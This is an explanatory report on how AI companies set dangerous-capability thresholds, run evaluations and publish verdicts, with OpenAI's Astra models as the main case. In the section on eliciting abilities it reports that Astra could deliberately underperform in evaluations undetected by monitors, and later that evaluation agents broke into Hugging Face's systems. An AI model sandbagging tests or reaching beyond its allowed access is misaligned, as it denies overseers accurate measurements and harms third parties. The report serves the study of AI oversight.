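# Threshold-based reporting of dangerous AI capabilities: what it communicates and what it omits

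## What it means to report against a capability threshold

Threshold-based reporting is a way of telling the public how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) model could be. The company that built the model describes a level of dangerous ability in advance, such as being able to help someone with ordinary science training make a known biological weapon. It then tests the model and announces whether the model has reached that level, without publishing the scores. The alternative, quantitative reporting, means publishing the scores with enough of the method for an outsider to interpret them.

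Such announcements come from the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and cover a few severe harms. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed the three most common harms: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

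### The basic terms

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards. Companies set out their thresholds, and what they will do if a model crosses them, in a published policy called a *safety framework*. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with a framework, nine of which used capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Some companies have two documents as a result. In May 2026 OpenAI published a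 Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit these rules (OpenAI, 2026), but it still defines its thresholds in its older Preparedness Framework.

The commitments in a framework take what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls an "if-then" form. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, then the company must apply stricter safeguards. *Safeguards* are the measures that keep a dangerous ability from being used: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who gets access, and securing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Securing the weights protects all the other safeguards, because a thief who has the weights can remove the trained refusals and run the model without any filter.

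To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, a company runs *dangerous capability evaluations*, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, for example. The company then describes the tests and the risks in a *model report*, often called a system card or model card, which it publishes with the model. The report usually includes a *threshold statement*, a sentence in which the company states that the model crossed the threshold, that it did not, or that the company could not show it had stayed below.

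*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes two versions of a model. The *pre-mitigation model* has no safeguards and refuses nothing, so testers use it to measure underlying ability. The *post-mitigation model* is the version that users get, with its safeguards in place. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents will score close to zero on a test about them, whatever it knows, so the meaning of a low score depends on which version was tested. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, in which case no pre-mitigation model exists until they build a "helpful-only" version for the evaluation.

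### One threshold in plain words

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

Nearly every word of that threshold narrows the claim. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the novice could have managed with the tools available in 2021, the baseline OpenAI uses. That date comes before today's AI models, so the company cannot argue that its model adds nothing because a competitor's model already gives the same help. A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes both complete laymen and trained weapons scientists. "Known" threats are existing ones, not newly designed agents. The help must also enable the novice to create the threat,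 not just to discuss it in a more informed way.

The threshold is based on severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has committed to meet a set security standard while developing a model that has reached High in this category, and to have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company.

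The threshold describes a person, a weapon and a kind of help, but gives no number. No laboratory can observe that help directly without letting novices try to build weapons. The company has to judge which test results amount to "meaningful" assistance, and a report that gives only the conclusion leaves out that judgment.

### The levels in use

OpenAI has two levels in each category. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts the difference briefly: High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open up routes that have no precedent. A model at Critical needs safeguards even while it is still in development. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.)

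Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. The table below bases its definition of CB-1 on *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on Anthropic's policy, and its definition of CB-2 on ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company documents. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. Older Anthropic reports use CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 instead, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

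Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026) describes this tier as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides the definitions.

| Company | Level | What a model at this level can do with chemical and biological weapons |
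|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Help novices, beyond what 2021 tools allow, to create known threats |
| OpenAI | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, make a threat from start to finish with no human involved |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons of catastrophic potential, and to deploy them |
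| Anthropic | CB-2 | Stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked Capability Level | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Help the same kinds of actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Threshold names can mislead anyone comparing companies. "Critical" is OpenAI's upper level, but Google uses the word for its main thresholds in every category, and the Google threshold in the table is nearer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Even similar thresholds have different definitions. OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe much the same person and sort of weapon, but Anthropic's definition includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. Google measures added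 harm against a world without generative AI, and its category also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Because of these differences, two companies could test equally capable models in good faith and publish opposite conclusions.

All three companies do agree on defining the thresholds by what the model could do without safeguards; Google writes of the risk "absent mitigation measures". A model that has crossed a threshold may therefore be reasonably safe to use if its safeguards are good. Safeguards may also barely work on a model that is below every threshold.

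### What the verdicts look like

OpenAI issued two kinds of verdict on its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more tests, *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the threshold met, the first time the company had put a model at that level. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, and *Safety overview* (2026) explained the verdict to the public: with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems without human guidance.

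"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence as much as the model. OpenAI attributed the change of verdict to more evidence and additional evaluations, and did not mention a change in Astra.

A developer can also be unsure of a "not crossed" verdict. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. The company added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". These remarks give readers much more information than the verdict alone, though neither is a score. Some verdicts also include a qualifier. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic assessed that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1.

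### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "threshold-based reporting" comes from the March 2025 FAR.AI paper by Bowen and colleagues. They reviewed what the leading developers had published about their models, looking for tests of both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions, and rarely found both.

OpenAI's system card for o1, a model released in 2024, came out best. It gave results before and after mitigation, with figures and descriptions of the methods, for tasks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, Anthropic instead tested what it called a "low-refusal" version and reported whether the models had crossed set thresholds, a practice Bowen and colleagues named threshold-based reporting. They objected that Anthropic had not defined "low-refusal", so nobody outside the company could tell how often the tested version still refused.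 They also objected that Anthropic had published no post-mitigation results, so readers could not judge whether the safeguards worked or would hold up on later, more dangerous models.

The other developers had published less:

- For Gemini 1.5, Google tested only the post-mitigation model, and reported that refusals had become more frequent without saying how frequent. Customers could at that time retrain the model on data of their own choosing, which in the view of Bowen and colleagues made the safeguards trivial to remove.
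- For Llama 3.1, Meta's public account of its weapons tests was a single sentence, to the effect that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". The sentence gave no clue to which version Meta had tested.
- DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation.
- Alibaba's report on Qwen-2 had a brief check of how often the model complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, and nothing on dangerous capabilities.

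This describes past practice, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all revised their frameworks. Bowen and colleagues also relied on published documents, so a company may have run tests that it never described. Independent testers could not supply the missing information, because they mostly worked with the post-mitigation models that companies offered to the public.

Bowen and colleagues proposed threshold-based reporting "at a minimum," meaning that a company should disclose whether a model crosses specific capability thresholds, even if it withholds the exact results for security reasons. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version for a general audience, added that companies should specify the thresholds beforehand and consider publishing raw scores, as OpenAI had for o1. Meta's sentence about Llama shows why even this minimum was worth proposing.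 It sounds like a threshold statement, but "meaningful uplift" doesn't refer to any published level that readers could compare it with.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about what the threshold is. Its survey describes Anthropic's models as crossing "performance thresholds", while its recommendation refers to "capability thresholds". A performance threshold is a score on a test, whereas a capability threshold is something the model can do in the world, such as help a novice make a known weapon. A model can reach the score without having the ability if the test is too easy, or have the ability and still fail the test.

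The paper's complaint about Anthropic is separate from the question of whether to publish scores. A company chooses whether to publish a verdict or a number, and it also chooses which version of the model to report on, with or without safeguards. Anthropic could have published every pre-mitigation score without telling readers anything about the safeguards. It could also have kept the scores private and published detailed refusal rates for the model its customers were using. Bowen and colleagues wanted reports to cover both versions and to include tests of how easily an attacker could get around the safeguards.

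A statement like Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.6 leaves three questions open. The first is whether the evidence supports the verdict, since the company itself calls part of the assessment subjective. The second is whether the safeguards work, which a result against a threshold defined without safeguards cannot show. The third is how soon a later, more capable model from the same developer might cross the threshold. A model just below the threshold and a model far below it are both reported as "not crossed", but the successor to the first could cross it within months.

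## How a company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

A company makes many decisions before it can state, usually in one sentence, whether a model has crossed a threshold. It chooses which harms to consider, how to describe the dangerous ability, which tests to use as proxies for it, and what score counts as crossing the threshold. It also chooses how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities during testing, how to weigh the results, who approves the conclusion, and how much to publish. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes these steps, and the company's documents on the model Astra show most of them in use.

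### From a feared harm to a threshold

A company starts with a *threat model*, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report on testing practice, developers first pick broad areas of risk and then work out detailed scenarios with specialists. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable and severe. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

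Those conditions determine which capabilities the public gets a verdict on. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it left persuasion out of the tracked categories because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The framework therefore has no threshold for political manipulation, even if an OpenAI model were exceptionally good at it.

The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes the hypothesis that novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, including the unwritten know-how that lets a scientist work out why an experiment failed. If the main obstacle is something else, such as getting materials, tests of laboratory skill will measure the wrong thing. OpenAI also considers biological threats potentially worse than chemical ones and uses its biology tests as the indicator for both, so the verdict "High in biological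 and chemical capability" depends mostly on biology.

Readers see a short summary of the threat model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews and approves the full version.

The company then writes the threshold, normally in words. In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft says it uses words because they allow flexibility while understanding of these risks is still at an early stage. But somebody must decide later what the words cover, such as what counts as "meaningful" assistance.

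### Thresholds written as benchmark scores

A company can avoid that problem by making a test score the threshold itself. METR names Magic and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, as companies that rely heavily on benchmarks. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) listed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory virology, with a threshold of "X% (e.g. 15%)". It also listed expert virologists' average score, which was 22.1%.

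By August 2025 xAI's framework had firm numbers, but for different tests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes two of them. xAI would accept a model for release if it answered dishonestly less than half the time on a test called MASK and answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

Outsiders can check numbers like these. For example, xAI had argued that Grok Code Fast 1's MASK results raised no serious concern because people would use the model mainly for coding. But according to the post, the criterion made no exception for coding models. That objection would be much harder to make to a threshold written in words.

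Both numbers measure how a model behaves, not what it can do, so a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon would still meet the 1-in-20 limit if it refused nearly every restricted query. The post calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. In December 2025, xAI still described its thresholds as quantitative in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). It issued a new version in June 2026, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), and expects "significant changes" as its models improve.

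### Tests and cut-off scores

A company that has written its threshold in words needs tests that approximate it. The easiest approach is to compare the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores lower on the same biology questions, it is probably no more dangerous. A *bottleneck assessment* tests the model for the skill that experts think attackers lack. In a *threat simulation*, people carry out a harmless version of a large part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure the difference in results. The simulation takes the most time and people, but as the Frontier Model Forum points out, it does not depend on a guess about which skill is the bottleneck.

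To decide whether a model has reached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI relies largely on four sets of questions about laboratory work, called bottleneck tests. It sets a *cut-off score* for each test in advance and calls this an "indicative threshold". The table gives the cut-offs for Astra. In the last column, Astra's refusals count as correct answers.

| Test | Cut-off | Where the cut-off comes from | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
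|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab procedures) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | The most common expert answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.4% | 63.5% |

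The cut-offs look firmer than they are because they come from measurements of people. The threshold is about helping novices, and its wording gives no reason to set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of experts. OpenAI had less basis for choosing cut-offs for the upper level, Critical. It introduced three new tests of biological design with Astra, wrote that setting a cut-off for each was "difficult", and chose provisional figures with the help of internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Companies can also disagree about the same test. xAI gave 15% as an example for the virology questions on which OpenAI uses 31%, although xAI was discussing what its safeguards should achieve and OpenAI was measuring underlying ability.

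A cut-off score can serve two purposes, and a test that is good for one may be poor for the other. If a model scores below a *rule-out* score, the company concludes that it lacks the dangerous ability. This works only if a model with that ability would be sure to pass the test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues more generally that success at the stand-in task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If a weapon can be built without the tested skill, a model could score low and still have the dangerous ability.

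If a model scores above the *rule-in* score, the company concludes that it has the dangerous ability being tested. This conclusion is sound only if no model without the ability could score that high. Multiple-choice questions are badly suited to this, since a model can answer them well and still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

OpenAI's indicative thresholds are closer to scores for ruling a capability out. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may clear it with no further action. If it exceeds them, OpenAI concludes only that it "may have reached" the capability threshold. A model can therefore score too high for OpenAI to rule out a capability without having demonstrated it.

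Some companies also set early-warning levels below the real threshold, because safeguards take time to build. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a method in which the developer picks a *precursor*, an ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and stops or takes precautions when a model shows it. They use the term "yellow lines" for levels beyond which development may continue only with extreme caution. The method fails if the dangerous ability arrives at the same time as the precursor, or after it but before the next test. They argue that nobody can yet predict the size of the gap between the two, or even be sure that it exists.

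OpenAI's first framework had a level of this kind, called Medium, which the company has since dropped. METR records that o1-preview and o1-mini reached it because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI later wrote that versions of its deep research tool without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. If OpenAI had reported only "not crossed", readers would have learned nothing about the margin between the model and the threshold.

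### Getting the model to show its full ability

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what the model can do. OpenAI aims to match a determined attacker, so its framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, at the model's most powerful settings and with the best available *scaffolds*, software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better method after release.

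How a company counts refusals can by itself change the result. Before any adjustment for refusals, Astra scored well below the cut-off on the tacit-knowledge questions in the table, but it had refused a great many of them. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model, and this put Astra above the cut-off. OpenAI therefore reported that Astra had exceeded three of the four cut-offs, when the unadjusted scores exceeded only two. For the new Critical tests, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model, which removes most of the problem.

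A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this in evaluations without its monitors noticing, at least when testers pushed it to. This makes a low score harder to trust, though it isn't evidence that Astra underperformed deliberately in the biology tests. A score alone also doesn't show how many prompts and tools the testers tried, or how long they kept trying.

### Judgement, sign-off and publication

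OpenAI's staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside testers, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, or a laboratory study. The group uses "holistic judgment" and can give less weight to a test it considers unsound.

OpenAI had to make that kind of judgement about Astra's biology results. Two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the cut-off may have been *saturated*, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High, as a precaution, and said that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

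The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, to make the assessment more objective. That separation matters less when, as at OpenAI, the executives who make the final decision also have a commercial interest in the release.

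For major releases, OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. The promise does not cover the Capabilities Report or the group's discussions. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, but the public has no such right and may never learn whether the advisers disagreed or the leadership overruled them.

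### The four statements a company can make

The published sentence takes one of four forms. The table shows what each form commits OpenAI to under its framework. Other companies' commitments differ in detail.

| Statement | What the company is claiming | What it commits OpenAI to |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | The model has the ability | At High, security controls during development and safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must achieve |
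| Not crossed | The model lacks the ability | No new safeguards for that threshold, until a new model or a significant change in how people can use this one |
| Cannot rule out | The evidence does not settle the question | Starting work on the safeguards before a formal decision, if the model appears likely to cross |
| Treated as crossed for precaution | The company will act as if the model had the ability, without claiming that it does | The same safeguards as for "crossed" |

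A "not crossed" statement is more useful when the company gives a reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* says its models were below Critical in cybersecurity because they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by themselves. This told readers which ability was missing and what to look for in the next model. If OpenAI releases a model's weights or lets customers retrain it, a "not crossed" verdict may no longer apply, and the company has to test again.

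"Cannot rule out" and "treated as crossed" are easy to confuse because they often appear together, but only "treated as crossed" describes what the company will do. A company could publish "cannot rule out" and change nothing. It could also apply safeguards as a precaution while its tests still suggest that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

Companies do not always distinguish between finding that a model has crossed a threshold and treating it as if it has. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) does, saying that OpenAI is "treating" the model as High in biology but that the model "does not reach" High in AI self-improvement. The Astra report is less consistent. Its summary of the results presents High in biology and chemistry as a finding, but its biology section says OpenAI is treating the model as High "precautionarily". The safeguards are the same either way, but someone who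 reads only the summary will believe OpenAI has established that Astra can help a novice make a weapon, when OpenAI has only chosen not to assume that it can't.

### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "crossed" in less than four weeks. The threshold was Critical in cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, and build working exploits for them without human intervention.
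- It can devise new strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its "cannot rule out" statement about Astra on 7 August 2026 on a few days of test results and expert assessments, and gave no scores. It said it was responding by isolating its test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, encrypting its weights and monitoring everything it did as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold.

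The verdict of 1 September came with more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working exploits. This score could not establish the first condition, because the model starts from flaws that other people have already found. OpenAI also suspected *contamination*, meaning that some of these flaws may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI reported that in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead.

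To get around this, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cut-off. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, which was closer to what the threshold describes than anything in the original test.

The expert assessments came closer still. OpenAI's specialists had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded against the public release after 12 more hours. On the operating system, it found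 unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

The outside security firm Irregular obtained more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any in the top category.

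OpenAI's announcement did not name the condition that Astra had met, although its summary follows the first one. That condition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but the framework does not define "many" or specify whether a browser counts as critical. OpenAI based the verdict on its investigation as a whole, not on a cut-off for any single test. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's results and stayed with "cannot rule out".

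Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model designated Critical until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. In this case, most of the pausing came before the designation. After agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Astra was not involved in the break-in. On 28 August, four days before declaring the threshold met, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, with new safety and security requirements in place.

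The safeguards include new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). They also limit customers' access. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features at first.

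## What published scores add to a threshold statement

OpenAI's verdict on Astra showed that the company considered the model dangerous enough to need its strictest safeguards. Irregular's scores showed how the model did on one set of tests, but not how worried readers should be. Each kind of report omits something the other includes. An invented example shows this best because none of its details are secret.

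### One result reported both ways

Suppose a company tests whether its models can work out why laboratory experiments failed. The test has 100 tasks, and the company rules the ability out if a model scores below a cut-off of 60. Model A solves 35 tasks and model B solves 58. (The test and the models are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold statement | Not crossed | Not crossed |
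| Tasks solved, out of 100 | 35 | 58 |
| Margin below the cut-off | 25 | 2 |
| Standard error | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 95% interval for the true rate | 26 to 44 | 48 to 68 |
| Chance that the true rate is 60 or higher | Less than 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 3 |

The *true rate* is the share of tasks a model would solve if the company could test it on an endless supply of similar ones. The 100 tasks are a sample, and a different 100 would have given a slightly different score. The *standard error* measures how much the score would typically vary between such samples. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For B, this is √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or 4.9 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

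B's score is 0.4 standard errors below the cut-off. If the errors are normally distributed, about a third of the distribution around B's score lies above the cut-off. A's score is more than five standard errors below the cut-off, so the chance that A really belongs above it is negligible.

The one-in-three figure assumes that every true rate was equally plausible before the test. Someone who knew that the company had trained B heavily on laboratory procedures might put the chance higher. Without assuming anything about which rates were plausible, we can calculate that a model with a true rate of exactly 60 would score 59 or lower about 46% of the time, so the company would report "not crossed" almost as often as "crossed".

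A longer test reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. If B solved 58% of 400 tasks, the chance that its true rate was 60% or higher would still be about one in five. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take about 1,650 tasks. Running the same 100 tasks several times helps less, because it averages out the luck in the model's answers but not in the choice of tasks.

This arithmetic doesn't account for mistakes in the testing itself. Poor elicitation makes a score too low, and adding more tasks doesn't correct that. How the company counts refusals can matter more than the standard error when the margin is this small. If B had refused five of the 42 tasks it failed, and the company counted refusals as successes, as OpenAI did for Astra's biology tests, B would score 63 and exceed the cut-off.

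The sentence "the model did not cross the threshold" therefore omits the margin and the uncertainty. It also omits three comparisons that would help a reader interpret the score:

- The trend. If B's predecessor solved 57 tasks, progress has nearly stopped. If it solved 30, the score has almost doubled in one generation.
- People's scores on the same test. If working scientists average 50, B already does better than they do, even though the company has concluded that it lacks the ability. If they average 90, B is still a poor substitute for one.
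- Other models' scores. B would stand out if every other model scored below 40, but not if several scored above 70.

The statement also gives the company's judgement of what the scores mean. Nobody can tell from a score of 58 out of 100 whether B could help a novice make a weapon. The company takes responsibility for its answer to that question, and its safety framework attaches duties to the answer. Publishing the score without a conclusion would not commit the company to anything.

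### Large differences inside one level

Suppose a third invented model, C, solves 61 tasks, and the company reports that it crossed the threshold. The company's statements group B with A, which solved 23 fewer tasks, and separate it from C, which solved three more. Yet two equally capable models would differ by at least three tasks about seven times in ten. Reporting only whether a model crossed the threshold can hide a large difference between models on the same side and exaggerate a small difference between models on opposite sides.

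OpenAI's verdicts on its GPT-6.2 models raise both problems. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company intends for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biological and chemical capability. It rated only Astra High in AI self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems.

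The first GPT-6 Astra was already at Critical in cybersecurity, so the statement about the new Astra is the same, but the two models' scores are quite different. Infobae, an Argentine news outlet, reported the results of an internal OpenAI test. The test used security flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. An attempt succeeded if the model got the target computer to run instructions of the attacker's choosing.

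| Model | Cybersecurity level | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 31.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | 50.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 53.5% |

The new Astra succeeded about 70% more often than the old one. Sol did almost as well as the new Astra, although it costs developers $2 per million input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and Astra costs $8. The three verdicts alone would not show that the cheaper model had overtaken the previous flagship on this test.

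Critical is also OpenAI's highest level, so the rating cannot rise further however much better the next models become at hacking. The AI newsletter thezvi said there should perhaps be another level above it. Until OpenAI adds one, readers have to follow progress in hacking through scores.

The percentages alone do not show how uncertain these scores are. The test appears to be the one OpenAI built for the first Astra, with 20 serious V8 flaws. All three percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 200, so each model may have made ten attempts at each flaw. If all 200 attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of three to four points. The 22-point gap between the two Astras would then be far too large to be due to chance, while the three-point gap between Sol and the new Astra could easily be.

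But ten attempts at the same flaw are not independent, since a model that misunderstands the flaw may fail every time. If all ten attempts at each flaw had the same result, the test would amount to 20 tasks, and each score would have a standard error of ten or eleven points. A gap of 22 points would then be much less conclusive, although the models presumably faced the same flaws, so neither had an easier set. Publishing the number of attempts and the result for each flaw would let readers estimate how independent the attempts were.

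### When every model gets full marks

Scores are less useful once a test is saturated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

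The two Astras have the same success rate, but AISI estimated that the median successful run cost $168 with the new Astra and $429 with the old one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* added that the new model's median run took about 15 hours, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The lower cost may matter as much for judging a threat as a higher success rate would, because an attacker with a fixed budget could afford more than twice as many attempts.

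Even a perfect score of 12 out of 12 has a margin of error, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting it. The score is strong evidence that the new Astra can usually do the task, but not that it always can.

Tests that no model has finished give readers a different kind of information. In Irregular's assessment of GPT-6.2, as Infobae reported, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. But the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved, and no model succeeded against a fully protected target. These results show where the ability of a "Critical" model currently ends, which neither the label nor a score of 100% can do. (Outside evaluators disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 had improved.)

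### A threshold between two similar models

OpenAI released two models on the same day with different self-improvement verdicts. These verdicts exaggerate the difference between the models when judged by some scores but not by others.

On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single measure of general ability, thezvi found the gap between Astra and Sol "very small". A reader who saw only the index might conclude that OpenAI had drawn an arbitrary line between near-equals. But thezvi also noted substantial differences between the two models on a number of other tests. The index measures general ability, while this threshold concerns AI research, so tests of research work are better evidence. OpenAI used five of them:

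| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, from their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
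| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a machine learning model from competition data, which OpenAI then ranks against reference solutions |

In thezvi's reading, the NanoGPT result was a "huge jump" and showed how quickly AI can go from little help on a task to a lot. A jump like that on a relevant test is a better reason to put a model in a higher category than a small lead on a general index. The jump also makes this case weaker than the invented one, in which only three tasks separated B from C.

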